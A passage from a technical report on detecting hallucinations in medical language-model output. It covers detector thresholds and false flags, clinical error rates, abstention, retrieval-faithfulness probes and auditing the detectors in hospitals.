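At the middle threshold, a doctor would have to check about ten flagged answers to find one error, and might well stop checking. At the strict threshold, each flag is more likely to be correct, but 34 of the 50 errors are missed.

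The assumption that scores follow bell curves fits the best available medical data fairly well, though real scores need not follow them. For the two linear probes that Obeso and colleagues tested on HealthBench, it predicts that a threshold flagging 10% of supported items would catch 60% and 62% of hallucinated ones. The probes actually caught 58% and 65%.

A better detector would raise fewer false flags, but most of its flags could still be wrong. With an AUROC of 0.90, catching 40 of the 50 errors would also raise 158 false flags, so about one flag in five would be right. For half of the flags to be right while still catching 40 errors, the AUROC would have to be about 0.97.

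### Error rates in clinical text

The 5% in this example is an assumption, and measured rates differ widely. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) report one of the lowest, 1.47% of sentences, in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They had a language model write 450 notes from transcripts of primary-care consultations, using 18 versions of the prompt and workflow on 25 consultations each. Two doctors checked every sentence against the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. Of 12,999 sentences, 191 contained a hallucination. The reviewers judged 84 of these to be major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

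The 1.47% is a rate per sentence. The notes averaged 29 sentences, so there was one hallucination for every two or three notes. If the detector from the example scored each sentence and caught 80% of the hallucinations, then in 1,000 sentences it would find 12 of about 15 and raise 358 false flags, so 3% of its flags would be right. A doctor would see about ten false flags in each note and one correct flag in every three notes. With the strict threshold, the detector would find five hallucinations and raise 49 false flags, so 9% would be right. For half the flags to be right while catching 80% of the errors, the AUROC would have to be about 0.99.

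Flagging whole notes would change the count, since up to 42% of the notes could have contained a hallucination, but the doctor would have to search each flagged note for it. Xiao, Soni and Wang (2026) developed Reverse Probing, which uses a model's internal state to locate uncertainty at particular words in a clinical summary. But flagging smaller units gives a detector more correct items to flag by mistake.

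The rate also depended heavily on the instructions. One prompt produced nine hallucinations in 25 notes, while a version that first extracted facts from the transcript produced 54 from the same consultations. Changing the prompt can therefore change the share of flags that are right, even with the same detector. Omissions were a larger problem than hallucinations, and a detector that scores only the note's sentences would miss all of them. The notes left out 1,712 relevant sentences from the transcripts, and 286 of these omissions were major, more than three times the number of major hallucinations.

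Other studies report much higher rates. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for research on medical summaries, cites published rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The range is probably wide partly because studies count different things, and a rate per sentence is usually lower than a rate per document. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* found rates of 23% to 25% in information drawn from reports of stroke procedures. In 45% of those hallucinations, the models gave the wrong side of the body. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* reports a mean rate of 33.6% when single models recommended stroke treatments and 20.6% when several model agents worked together.

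If 24% of answers were wrong, the example detector would catch 192 of 240 errors and raise 276 false flags, so 41% of its flags would be right. Flags are more likely to be right when the model makes more errors, but a hospital has less reason to use such a model.

### Choosing a threshold by harm

The right threshold depends on how much worse a missed error is than a false flag, so it can differ between clinics. In the table of flags, moving from the strict threshold to the middle one catches about 24 more errors and adds 298 false flags, or 12.5 for each extra error caught. The move is worthwhile if a missed error is more than 12.5 times as harmful as a needless check. Loosening the threshold further, to catch 90% of the errors, adds about 33 false flags for each extra error caught. A hospital can make this comparison from a graded sample of its own answers, without calibrated probabilities.

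Calibrated probabilities are needed when harm varies from answer to answer. The rule in *HARISSA* refers an answer to a person whenever the expected harm of showing it exceeds the burden of a referral, so the threshold differs by content. A 3% chance that a note wrongly says "methotrexate daily" deserves a check more than a 30% chance that it misstates the day of a routine appointment. With raw scores as distorted as those in the medical test, the rule would send the wrong answers for review. Asgari and colleagues found major hallucinations most often in the plan section of the notes, which records treatment and follow-up, so a lower threshold there would be a sensible start.

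### Withholding flagged answers

A system can withhold an answer instead of showing it with a warning. A risk-coverage curve plots the share of answers that users still see (coverage) against the share of those answers that are wrong (risk). In the example with 50 errors, showing everything gives 100% coverage and a 5% risk. The strict threshold gives 94% coverage and a 3.6% risk, and the middle one gives 61% coverage and a 1.6% risk. To reduce the risk to 1.1%, the system would have to withhold more than half of its answers, nearly all of them correct.

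Conformal prediction is a way to choose the threshold with a statistical guarantee. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, applied it to multiple-choice medical questions. The method returns a set of options, C(x), that satisfies

P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − α

where y is the correct option for question x and α is the error rate the user will accept. The team set α at 0.1, so that the set should contain the correct option at least 90% of the time. They used 30% of the questions for calibration. In the simpler of their two versions, each calibration question gets a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct option. The value that 90% of these scores do not exceed becomes the limit. For a new question, the set includes every option whose score is within the limit.

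Suppose the limit is 0.85, so the set includes every option with a probability of at least 0.15. If a model gives "once a week" 0.70, "once a day" 0.20 and two other options 0.05 each, the set contains the first two, and the system could send the question to a pharmacist because the set has more than one option. But if the model gives the wrong answer, "once a day", a probability of 0.97, the set contains only that answer. The guarantee permits such failures in up to 10% of questions, and the model's most confident mistakes are likely to be among them.

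A developer can set a probe's threshold in a similar way, by collecting answers known to be wrong and picking the threshold that flags 90% of them. This controls missed errors but not false flags, which would number 510 in the example. The procedure also takes a lot of grading, because at a 5% error rate somebody has to check about 2,000 answers to find 100 wrong ones.

Both guarantees require the calibration questions and the new questions to be exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same mixture. Machcha and colleagues met this condition by randomly splitting each dataset. A hospital breaks it by switching models, opening the system to a new department or moving from typed questions to ward shorthand. The guarantee also holds only on average, so 90% coverage over 1,000 questions could mean 93% on 900 common questions and 63% on 100 questions about dosing.

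### Leaving the decision to the model

A hospital could avoid thresholds if models reliably declined to answer when they should. Machcha and colleagues tested this by removing essential details from examination questions and adding an option to abstain. Human annotators judged that abstaining was right in 78% of the cases they reviewed, but the model abstained in only 13% of the cases where they thought it should. When it did abstain, the annotators agreed 71% of the time, which the team takes as a sign that it rarely abstains unnecessarily. The evidence for this is thin, because the percentages match five appropriate abstentions out of seven, in a sample of 49 cases, and a model that abstained at random would have been right 78% of the time.

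Larger models and step-by-step reasoning brought little improvement in that study. Reasoning helped more in *CLEAR* (2026), which replaced the correct option with "None of the above" and found that most of its 17 models chose this option more often when they reasoned first. This may be because a model in *CLEAR* can reject each option on its merits, whereas in the other test it has to detect that something is missing from the question. *CLEAR* also offered "I don't know" and "I need assistance" to test whether the wording of the opt-out choice matters.

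Current models still differ greatly in when they hold back from making a diagnosis. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested Qwen 3.8, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT 5.6 Terra on 50 synthetic patient cases, each with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the evidence revealed. In each of these 200 states, a model could make a diagnosis, ask for one more piece of information or defer to a clinician. The three models did not all choose the same action in 137 states. With all the evidence revealed, Gemini made a diagnosis in 92% of cases, while Qwen asked for more information in half of them, although none remained.

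Yang and Wu also compared Qwen with a version that could only decide or abstain. The option to ask prevented some wrong diagnoses but also some correct ones. Qwen made a diagnosis in 68% of cases when it chose which fact to see and in 57% when the fact was revealed at random, though the statistical evidence for this difference was borderline. Choosing the fact did not reliably produce more correct diagnoses. A model's willingness to answer is therefore a poor substitute for an error score checked against graded answers.

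## Does detection work when the answer draws on retrieved documents or patient records?

When a model answers from a guideline or summarises a patient's record, a detector can compare the answer with the text it came from. Detectors that do this find unsupported statements fairly well on data similar to their training data, including real discharge summaries. But several detectors did no better than guessing on a new dataset, and a document can support a false answer.

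### Supported but wrong, and right without support

Suppose a clinic's files hold two versions of its methotrexate protocol. The current one requires blood tests every two weeks until the dose is stable, and an outdated one requires them every three months. The search finds the outdated version, and the model tells the doctor to test every three months. The answer matches its source, so a detector that looks for unsupported statements would not flag it. The patient's blood count could then fall for weeks before anybody notices.

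This example is invented, but *Reverse Probing* (Xiao, Soni and Wang, 2026) tested a detector on real discharge summaries that include the opposite case. A doctor's summary for a patient admitted with double vision said to continue the home dose of metoprolol and simvastatin. Medical experts marked the medication as unsupported because they could not find it in the account of the hospital stay. The advice may well have been right, since the doctor could have known the patient's usual drugs from elsewhere in the record.

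Small models often follow a document that is wrong. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested six models of 3 to 13 billion parameters on trivia questions with different documents. Llama 3 8B answered 71% of questions correctly without a document and 89% with a correct one. When the researchers replaced the right answer in the document with a wrong one, accuracy fell to 36%. An irrelevant document lowered accuracy to 58%.

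A detector for record summaries should therefore check faithfulness, and one for guideline questions must also check correctness. Checking the document's date would probably catch the outdated protocol more reliably than any probe.

### How a detector traces an answer to its source

Detectors for this setting estimate how much of an answer came from the supplied text and how much from the model's training. One clue is attention, the set of weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. A model has many attention heads, each with its own weights. *Lookback Lens* (2024), by Chuang and colleagues, computes a ratio for every head and every token of the answer:

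ratio = A_source / (A_source + A_answer)

*LEMON* (2026) explains that A_source is the average attention per token of the prompt, which includes the documents, and A_answer is the average per token of the answer so far. Suppose the prompt has 200 tokens and the answer has 20. If a head gives 80% of its attention to the prompt, A_source is 0.8/200, or 0.004, and A_answer is 0.2/20, or 0.010. The ratio, A_source/(A_source + A_answer), is 0.004/0.014, or 0.29. Low ratios suggest that the model is continuing its own text without drawing much on the source. A classifier combines the ratios from all the heads and needs about 1,000 to 2,000 labelled examples for training. Attention is only indirect evidence, because a model can attend to "once weekly" in a record and still write "daily".

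*ReDeEP* (2024), by Sun and colleagues, adds a measure of how much the model uses its stored knowledge. Its external context score measures how close in meaning the model's output is to the passage that an attention head attends to most. Its parametric knowledge score measures how much the model's feed-forward layers, which hold much of its stored knowledge, change the next-token prediction. A low context score with a high knowledge score suggests that the model answered from memory.

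Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *InterpDetect*, computed both scores with a 0.6-billion-parameter model and trained a classifier on them, using questions about company financial reports. When GPT-4.1 mini wrote the answers, the classifier caught 94% of the unfaithful ones, and 63% of its flags were right. GPT-5, judging the same answers, caught 66%, and 92% of its flags were right. The classifier missed fewer unfaithful answers but raised far more false flags, so the better choice depends on which mistake does more harm.

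A more direct test is to remove the source and see what changes. The software runs the same text through a model twice, with and without the record, and compares the probability of each token:

change = ln p(with record) − ln p(without record)

Suppose a record says "methotrexate 15 mg once weekly" but the summary says "daily". If the model gives "daily" a probability of 0.30 without the record and 0.03 with it, the log probability changes by ln(0.03/0.30), or −2.30. The record made the word less likely, which is a reason to flag it. If "weekly" rises from 0.60 to 0.95, the change is +0.46. But if the model already gave "weekly" a probability of 0.94 from general knowledge, the record would barely raise it, and a correct word would look unsupported. Detectors therefore combine this measure with others.

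*LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) replaces the documents with random ones and measures how much the model's predictions change. It weighs that change against a measure of stored knowledge, which is higher when the model settles on its next token only in late layers. *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) compares each answer token's hidden state with and without the documents. It also accounts for the influence of earlier words, because a later sentence may rely on a fact the answer has already taken from the documents. Both papers also test their detectors on other models' answers, so a hospital could use them with a closed commercial model if the hospital can see the retrieved documents.

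Yeh and colleagues assume that the retrieved documents are relevant, correct and sufficient. They tested this assumption by deleting up to 30% of the documents' sentences, and performance held up for three of their four models. But deleting sentences doesn't test how well detection works when a document is complete but wrong, like the outdated methotrexate protocol.

Developers can also train the detector and the language model together. Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026) did this in *RAGognizer*, using questions about facts too recent for the models to have learned in training. The supplied documents could not answer half of these questions. The hallucination rate of Llama-2-7B fell from 57% to 13%, partly because the model declined more of the unanswerable questions. Like the adapters described earlier, this method changes the model, so a hospital would have to test the model again.

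### Predicting whether the answer is correct

Most of these methods look for unfaithful answers. *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* (Liu, Tang and Tung, 2026) instead trains a detector, BEATRICE, to predict whether an answer is correct. BEATRICE combines hidden states, token probabilities, attention and the size of the changes each layer makes. The researchers tested it mainly on Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with about 9 billion parameters. The questions covered general knowledge, none were specifically medical, and many required the model to combine facts from several passages. A larger model graded the answers, and a human check of 100 grades confirmed 98 of them.

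The table shows AUROCs with documents in the prompt. The first column covers new questions from the three datasets used in training, and the second covers questions from three other datasets. In both, the documents came with the datasets. The third column covers questions from all six datasets, with documents retrieved by searching Wikipedia.

| Detector | Training collections | Other collections | Wikipedia search |
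|---|---|---|---|
| BEATRICE | 0.93 | 0.90–0.95 | 0.89 |
| Single hidden-state probe | 0.89 | 0.85–0.92 | 0.85 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.85 | 0.78–0.91 | 0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.77 | 0.56–0.84 | 0.68 |
| ReDeEP | 0.66 | 0.67–0.73 | 0.65 |
| LUMINA | 0.60 | 0.62–0.70 | 0.57 |

These are strong results for BEATRICE, but the 0.93 pools three collections of very different difficulty. With documents, the model got 49% of the questions wrong in the hardest collection and 7% in the easiest. Given these error rates, a detector that used only the collection each question came from would score about 0.77, the same as semantic entropy. Within the individual collections, BEATRICE scored 0.83, 0.87 and 0.95, higher than the single probe in all three.

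Most of BEATRICE's lead over that probe comes from its hidden-state part, which scored 0.929 by itself, compared with 0.932 for the full detector. This part differs from the simple probe mainly in using a small neural network that reads all the tokens of the documents, question and answer. The other signals helped more on two of the unfamiliar collections, where they added 0.016 and 0.019.

A simple classifier that used only the words of the question, answer and documents scored 0.90 on the training collections, slightly above the single probe. On the other collections it fell to between 0.81 and 0.86, and a larger text model that Liu, Tang and Tung fine-tuned for the task fell as low as 0.62. The advantage of using internal states was largest on unfamiliar questions, which is some of the better evidence that they carry information beyond the wording.

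ReDeEP and LUMINA may score poorly here because they were designed to detect unfaithful answers, and this test measures correctness. In their own tests of faithfulness, Yeh and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.86 for LUMINA on one dataset and 0.92 to 0.99 on another.

BEATRICE does not fully avoid the problem of misleading documents either. Liu, Tang and Tung found that its attention signals favour answers that appear word for word in the documents. These signals changed only about 6% of its decisions, usually for the better. But when a wrong answer appeared in the document, 89% of the changes were mistakes on the training collections, and all were mistakes on the two other collections examined. If the clinic's search returned the outdated protocol, these signals would push the score for "every three months" in the wrong direction.

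### Using the score to search again

The same team used BEATRICE to control when a system searches for documents. The model first answers from memory, and the detector estimates the chance that the answer is correct. If the estimate is at least 0.6, the system shows the answer without searching. Otherwise it retrieves three passages, has the model answer again and scores the new answer. It can repeat this for up to four rounds, adding the latest answer to the search query and skipping passages it has already used. It stops when an answer reaches 0.6. If none does, it returns the highest-scoring answer and marks it as untrusted.

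In one of the team's examples, the question was which gemstone is at the centre of Wilkie Collins's novel *The Moonstone*. The model first answered "Moonstone", which scored 0.57. After a search it answered "Diamond", which scored 0.90, and the system returned that answer. Similarly, if a model answered "once a day" to a question about methotrexate dosing, a low score could trigger a search that finds the weekly dose.

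Averaged over the six collections, this system got more answers exactly right than the alternatives the team tested, and it generated fewer than four answers per question. A system that used much more computation, generating over thirteen answers per question, did better on the two hardest collections.

The threshold of 0.6 would be too low for drug doses. Liu, Tang and Tung converted the scores to probabilities with isotonic regression, so an answer that barely passes has roughly a 40% chance of being wrong. They chose the threshold to maximise correct answers within a limit on computation, without considering harm. The clinic in the earlier example considered one wrong dose as bad as twenty needless calls to the pharmacist, so it would need a threshold of 0.95. The system would then search far more often and leave more answers marked as untrusted.

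### Unsupported words in discharge summaries

Reverse Probing is the closest of these methods to a clinical safeguard. Xiao and colleagues used 100 discharge summaries written by doctors and 100 generated by language models, all based on records from one Boston hospital. Each summary came with the brief hospital course, a clinical account of the patient's stay. Two medical experts marked every passage in the summary that this account did not support.

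The detector runs each summary through an open-weight model twice, once with the hospital course and once without it. This model does not have to be the one that wrote the summary. For each token, the detector collects up to 454 measurements (886 for the largest models), including attention to the record, hidden-state statistics and the change in probability described above. A classifier then scores each token. The most useful single measurement was how much the record changed the model's overall evidence for possible next words. Scores for neighbouring tokens also helped, since unsupported tokens tend to occur together.

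The table gives results for two medical models, using whichever of the team's classifiers did best on each measure. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve.

| Summaries | Unsupported tokens | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor-written | 7.3% | 0.88–0.89 | 0.50–0.55 |
| Model-generated | 2.05% | 0.88–0.94 | 0.28–0.29 |

Precision is positive predictive value, and recall is the share of errors that the detector catches. The curve plots precision against recall at every threshold, and the area under it (AUPRC) is roughly the average precision across all recall levels. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the base rate, which here is 0.07 for the doctors' summaries and 0.02 for the generated ones.

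AUPRC is more informative than AUROC when errors are rare because it accounts for the number of false flags. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.90 on both doctors' summaries and generated summaries, and its scores follow the bell curves assumed in the previous section. A threshold that flags 10% of supported tokens would then catch about 70% of unsupported ones. In 10,000 tokens from doctors' summaries, it would correctly flag about 515 and wrongly flag about 927, so 36% of the flags would be right. In 10,000 tokens from generated summaries, it would correctly flag about 144 and wrongly flag about 980, so only 13% would be right.

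By this standard, Reverse Probing is useful but not accurate enough to run without review. It clearly beat the eight general-purpose methods adapted for comparison, none of which exceeded an AUPRC of 0.13 on the doctors' summaries. It also processed 100 summaries in under 20 minutes, while methods based on repeated sampling took seven to eight hours. But at an AUPRC of 0.29, most of its flags on generated summaries would be false at many thresholds.

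The results were weaker with larger models. On doctors' summaries, AUPRC was 0.50 to 0.60 for the four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 0.36 to 0.39 for the two with 70 billion. On generated summaries, Reverse Probing with Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.19, barely above the best competing method's 0.18. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this is because larger models are more confident about everything and the detector samples too few of their extra layers. The evidence from generated summaries is also limited, since each test used about 20 summaries, which would contain only about 23 unsupported passages at the average rate.

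The share of unsupported tokens was more than three times as high in doctors' summaries as in generated ones. Doctors could use knowledge that was missing from the hospital course, as in the metoprolol example, so the higher share does not mean that they made more mistakes. If a hospital gave the detector only that document, the detector would flag many true statements, so the system should search the rest of the patient's record before it shows a warning.

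### Findings in radiology reports

The source can also be an image. In *ReXTrust*, Hardy, Kim and colleagues (2024) built a detector for MedVersa, a model that writes reports on chest X-rays. They split each report into single findings, such as "there is pneumonia", and trained a small network on the hidden states of each finding's tokens. GPT-4o labeled each finding by comparing it with the radiologist's report on the same X-ray, and any finding that report did not fully support counted as a hallucination.

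On 424 studies from 58 patients held out of training, ReXTrust had an AUROC of 0.875, and 0.896 for findings that would call for treatment or follow-up. The best competing method, which checks repeated reports for disagreement, scored 0.80.

ReXTrust's AUPRC of 0.83 isn't comparable with Reverse Probing's much lower figure, because a high AUPRC is easier to reach when hallucinations are common. Hallucinated findings must have been common in the radiology test, since even the weakest method, with an AUROC of 0.60, had an AUPRC of 0.53.

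Some of the weakest results were for urgent findings. Hardy and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, for the findings on which the detector was most confident. F1 was 0.91 for pneumonia but only 0.62 for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung that can need emergency treatment, and 0.58 for findings about tubes. A misplaced breathing tube can also be an emergency. A hospital would need separate results for such findings, because the overall AUROC doesn't show how well the detector works on each type.

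The labels have the same limitation as those for discharge summaries. If a radiologist left a minor finding out of the report, the detector learned to treat a correct mention of it as an error. The X-rays also came from the same Boston hospital as the discharge summaries, so neither study shows whether a detector trained at one hospital would work at another.

### When the documents or the task change

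Tests on general data suggest that such a move could go badly. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) examined detectors on RAGTruth, a widely used collection of answers in which human annotators marked unsupported passages. Its three tasks are answering questions, summarising news and turning structured data into text. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of its data-to-text answers, 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries.

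This gives detectors a shortcut like the one in the pooled medical examinations. A rule that flagged every data-to-text answer and nothing else had an AUROC of 0.71 on RAGTruth, compared with 0.73 and 0.75 for the two versions of ReDeEP. Within single tasks, the token-level version scored only 0.40 to 0.64 for this model, so much of its apparent performance came from differences between the tasks.

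ReDeEP does not train a probe on labelled answers in the usual way, but users have to choose which attention heads and layers it uses. With Llama-3-8B, it scored 0.62 on Dolly, another collection of answers based on documents, when those settings were chosen on Dolly itself. When they were chosen on RAGTruth, it scored 0.50 on Dolly, the same as guessing. Four types of probe trained on RAGTruth did similarly poorly on SQuAD, a set of questions about supplied passages, scoring between 0.48 and 0.55.

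Logistic-regression probes also scored lower when the task changed within RAGTruth. One trained on answers to questions scored 0.57 on that task and 0.53 on summaries. Another trained on summaries scored 0.60 on summaries and 0.53 on answers to questions. Neither was good even on its own task. A hospital should not assume that a detector built for literature questions will also work on discharge summaries.

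BEATRICE generalized much better, with AUROCs of at least 0.90 on three collections absent from its training data. But those collections, like its training data, consist of factual questions with short answers, so the change was smaller than the one from questions to summaries. BEATRICE also had far more training data, about 60,000 examples with documents, and used a newer model. It is unclear how much each of these differences contributed.

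Results for the same method on the same dataset can disagree. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that Azaria and Mitchell's probe was no better than chance on RAGTruth. Furumai and colleagues tested the probe on only the question-answering part of RAGTruth and found an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.89 for whole answers. Their data included answers from several language models, so a detector could have scored higher partly by recognising which model wrote an answer. The same concern applies to their own method, CORTEX, which had a token-level AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94 and an average precision of 0.55 to 0.59.

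All the tests in this section used research datasets, not a clinical search product or a hospital's live record system. A hospital considering such a detector could start with a few hundred of its own questions and summaries. Clinicians would grade each answer twice, once for whether the documents support it and once for whether it is true. The sample should include some outdated protocols and incomplete records, because the two grades are most likely to differ in those cases.

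## Can a hospital audit the detector and explain its flags?

Suppose the detector flags "15 mg once a day" in the methotrexate answer. The doctor wants to know what is wrong with it. The hospital's chief pharmacist wants to know what kinds of error the probe responds to, and the safety committee wants evidence for the vendor's claim that it catches 80% of errors. People describe all three as requests for transparency, but each needs different evidence. A hospital can check the 80% figure by grading enough answers. Current methods can often show the doctor which words are doubtful but rarely why, and researchers know little about what hallucination probes respond to in general.

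### A formula without a reason

In the earlier example, the three numbers in the hidden state contributed 0.6, −0.4 and 1.0 to the error score. An auditor can reproduce this score exactly and see that the third number raised it most. But the third number has no agreed meaning, and a real hidden state has thousands of such numbers. Telling the doctor that number 2,117 was high would not lead them to question the word "day".

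A probe is a list of weights, and inspecting them doesn't show whether the probe responds to false statements or to a shortcut such as sentence length. Tayebi Arasteh had to compare the probes for strength of evidence with a text classifier to find that they relied largely on vocabulary.

### No short list of hallucination neurons

The detector's flags would be easier to explain if a few neurons carried the signal. Vankadaru and colleagues looked for such neurons among the 11,008 to 14,336 in the feed-forward part of a layer. They ranked the neurons by how well each one alone separated wrong answers from right ones, then trained probes on the top-ranked neurons and on random sets of the same size. The probes on top-ranked neurons did clearly better only when the sets had fewer than about 50 neurons. At about 300 neurons, the probes on random sets did just as well.

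The team also trained a sparse probe, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, to see how many neurons it would keep. Another test used only the direction along which the activations varied most. The table gives the AUROCs for all four question sets combined. Its last column repeats the score of a hypothetical detector that knows only which set a question comes from.

| Model | Selected neurons | Random neurons | Neurons kept by sparse probe | One direction | Set only |
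|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.81 | 0.81 | 3,806 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 1,619 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.77 | 0.76 | 1,767 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.86 | 0.86 | 3,046 | 0.79 | 0.67 |

Even the list of top neurons depends on small choices. The team measured each neuron's activity in two ways, and the resulting probes differed by no more than 0.003 in AUROC in almost every case. Yet the two lists of top 50 neurons shared only one to four neurons, depending on the model. If a vendor named "the hallucination neurons" behind a flag, the selection would be arbitrary.

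The single direction may not represent error, even though it looks like a simpler explanation. For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, it scored the same as a shortcut that uses only the question set each question came from, so it may mostly distinguish kinds of question. This could also partly explain why random neurons do so well, since almost any few hundred neurons can probably be used to tell what kind of question the model is answering. Llama's result is harder to dismiss because its direction scored well above the shortcut.

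### Detecting an error and correcting it

A signal can accompany an error without causing it. Researchers test for causation by steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs and checking whether the answer changes. Vankadaru and colleagues steered the neurons that contributed most, the single main direction, and the line between the average activations for wrong and right answers. Steering the selected neurons moved the output by 0.012 on their measure, compared with 0.008 for random neurons, a difference that could be due to chance. Stronger steering did not make correct answers more likely.

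Across the 16 combinations of model and question set, targeted steering never did significantly better than the controls. Several of the tests on automatic PubMedQA questions had little chance of detecting a benefit because they had fewer than 50 wrong answers to correct. The larger examination sets had plenty of wrong answers but showed no benefit either.

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in clinical triage. Doctors had judged 144 of 400 patient cases to be hazardous, and Qwen2.5-7B detected 65 of them (45%). A probe on the same model's hidden states separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.98. Both figures exaggerate the gap. A better keyword search of the model's replies raised its detection rate to 73%. Half of the cases came from a doctor and were mostly hazardous, while the other half were real patient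 messages and mostly harmless. A probe that only told the two sources apart would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.83.

The most successful attempt at correction fixed only 19 of the 79 missed hazards and undid 4 of the 65 correct detections. Basu and colleagues suggest using a probe as an independent monitor that sends doubtful cases to a person.

Liu, Liu and Wright (2026), in *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, modestly improved an 8-billion-parameter model by steering it, which meant strengthening internal features associated with reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 56.8% to 59.7% on MedQA and from 70.8% to 73.9% on PubMedQA. Steering changed how the model handled every question, so it is a way to improve a model slightly rather than to repair a flagged answer. A vendor that offers automatic correction should report how many wrong answers it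 fixed and how many right answers it made wrong.

### Marking the words and the missing evidence

A flag is more useful if it marks the doubtful words, even when it gives no reason. The probes of Obeso and colleagues score each token, so the software can highlight tokens according to their scores. In one legal text, the highlighting marked an invented detail about where an event took place. A highlight on "day" in the methotrexate answer would show the doctor where to look, but not that the dose should be weekly.

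When the answer comes from documents, the system can also show the marked claim beside the passage that should support it. If the summary has "daily" where the record has "once weekly", the doctor can see the problem without trusting the probe. The comparison gives the doctor a reason to act, though it doesn't explain how the probe produced its score. The search for the passage can fail, so the display should distinguish "the record contradicts this" from "no support found".

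### Features with names

Sparse autoencoders are the main attempt to explain the score itself. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state h as a combination of many possible features, only a few of which are active at a time:

h = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + r

Each d is the direction of one feature, each z is the strength of that feature in this hidden state, and r is the remainder that the features leave out. People or language models then name each feature by reading the texts in which it is most active. With a linear probe, the score divides in the same way:

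w·h = z₁(w·d₁) + z₂(w·d₂) + … + w·r

Suppose the detector's score, w·h, is 1.2 for a flagged dose. A feature named "number without support" might contribute 0.7 and a feature for drug names 0.1, leaving 0.4, a third of the score, unexplained. The doctor could still see that the flag came mainly from an unsupported number.

*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) applies this principle in RAGLens, a detector for answers based on documents. One of its features in Llama-3.1-8B is active on ages, dates and other specifics that the source does not mention. On Llama-2-7B's answers in RAGTruth, RAGLens detected errors with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.75 for ReDeEP. But its readable features did not make it reliable on a new task. A version trained on data-to-text answers scored only 0.54 on summaries.

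The team also tested whether the extra detail helps a model revise its answers, none of which were medical. Human annotators found hallucinations in 71% of 45 original answers. The figure fell to 62% after the model received a bare warning and to 56% after it also received the marked words. The difference between the two kinds of feedback is about three answers, though three automatic judges found the same order on 450 answers.

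*HalluSAE* (2026) links features to particular kinds of error, including shifted numbers and confused names. A shifted number is close to the methotrexate mistake, so such a feature would be valuable if it worked on clinical text. General sparse autoencoders may not be detailed enough for this. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) reports that autoencoders trained on broad data mostly capture common, generic patterns and fail to reconstruct much of the model's activations. The researchers got better reconstructions by training only on medical text.

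Features also work differently in different medical models. Modi, Krull and Johnson (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on 1 billion tokens from 50,000 clinical notes. In MedGemma-27B, the strongest features represented which word was present, while weaker ones represented its meaning in context. OpenBioLLM-70B spread information evenly across features. A doctor using MedGemma might therefore learn little more from a list of the strongest features than which words were in the answer. Modi and colleagues recommend that hospitals validate each model architecture separately. Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz (2026) also studied MedGemma-27B and found that its bias towards a user's wrong hint was spread over many features, which would make the bias hard to describe in a short message.

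The closest thing to a clinical audit trail was developed for a task other than hallucination detection. Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, used intensive-care discharge notes to predict deaths within 30 days. Models trained on such notes can learn to rely on templates and stock phrases, which may differ between hospitals. The method subtracts features that a language model has labelled irrelevant, then lists how much each remaining concept contributed to a prediction. On 30 notes, these estimates correlated at 0.94 with the effect of actually removing each concept. This supports the contribution estimates, but the concept names can still be wrong. No study has yet shown that such a list helps clinicians judge a hallucination flag.

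### What an audit should record

An audit starts with the labels. A hospital should know who graded the answers used to train and test the probe, against which sources, and how often the graders disagreed. Labels taken from exam answer keys can also be wrong. OpenAI's o1, now superseded, missed 63 of 1,273 MedQA questions according to the key. Liu, Liu and Wright traced these 63 to their original question banks and found that 26 (41%) were faulty. Of those, 14 lacked a necessary figure and 12 had ambiguities that the banks had since corrected.

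Faulty questions matter most when testing strong models. A model that missed 29% of the same questions, like the Llama model in the probe study, would have about 370 apparent errors, and the 26 faulty questions could explain at most 7% of them. If a hospital tested one of today's leading models on old examination questions, it might mostly be measuring how well the detector finds faulty questions.

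The record should also identify the exact system under test: the language model's version and numerical precision, the probe's weights, layer and token, any correction applied to its scores, and the threshold. It should include the prompt too, because Modi and colleagues found that changing the prompt format alone could shift accuracy in cancer staging by more than 50%. If a vendor changes any of these items, old results may no longer apply.

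The system should log the score of every answer, including those it does not flag, because a log of flags alone cannot show what the detector missed. It could also store the hidden states so that the hospital could test a new probe on old answers. Storing 10,000 hidden states a day at 8 kilobytes each would take about 30 gigabytes a year. Hidden states can carry information about patients, so they need the same protection as the text.

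Before clinicians see any flags, the hospital should run a silent trial. The detector scores real questions and summaries in the background, and clinicians grade a random sample without seeing the scores, because the scores could influence their judgment. The trial shows how many flags the detector would raise on the hospital's own notes, abbreviations and mix of patients. The hospital should break the results down by specialty and by patient group, such as age or first language.

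### How many answers to grade

The number of errors needed to estimate sensitivity, another name for recall, is approximately

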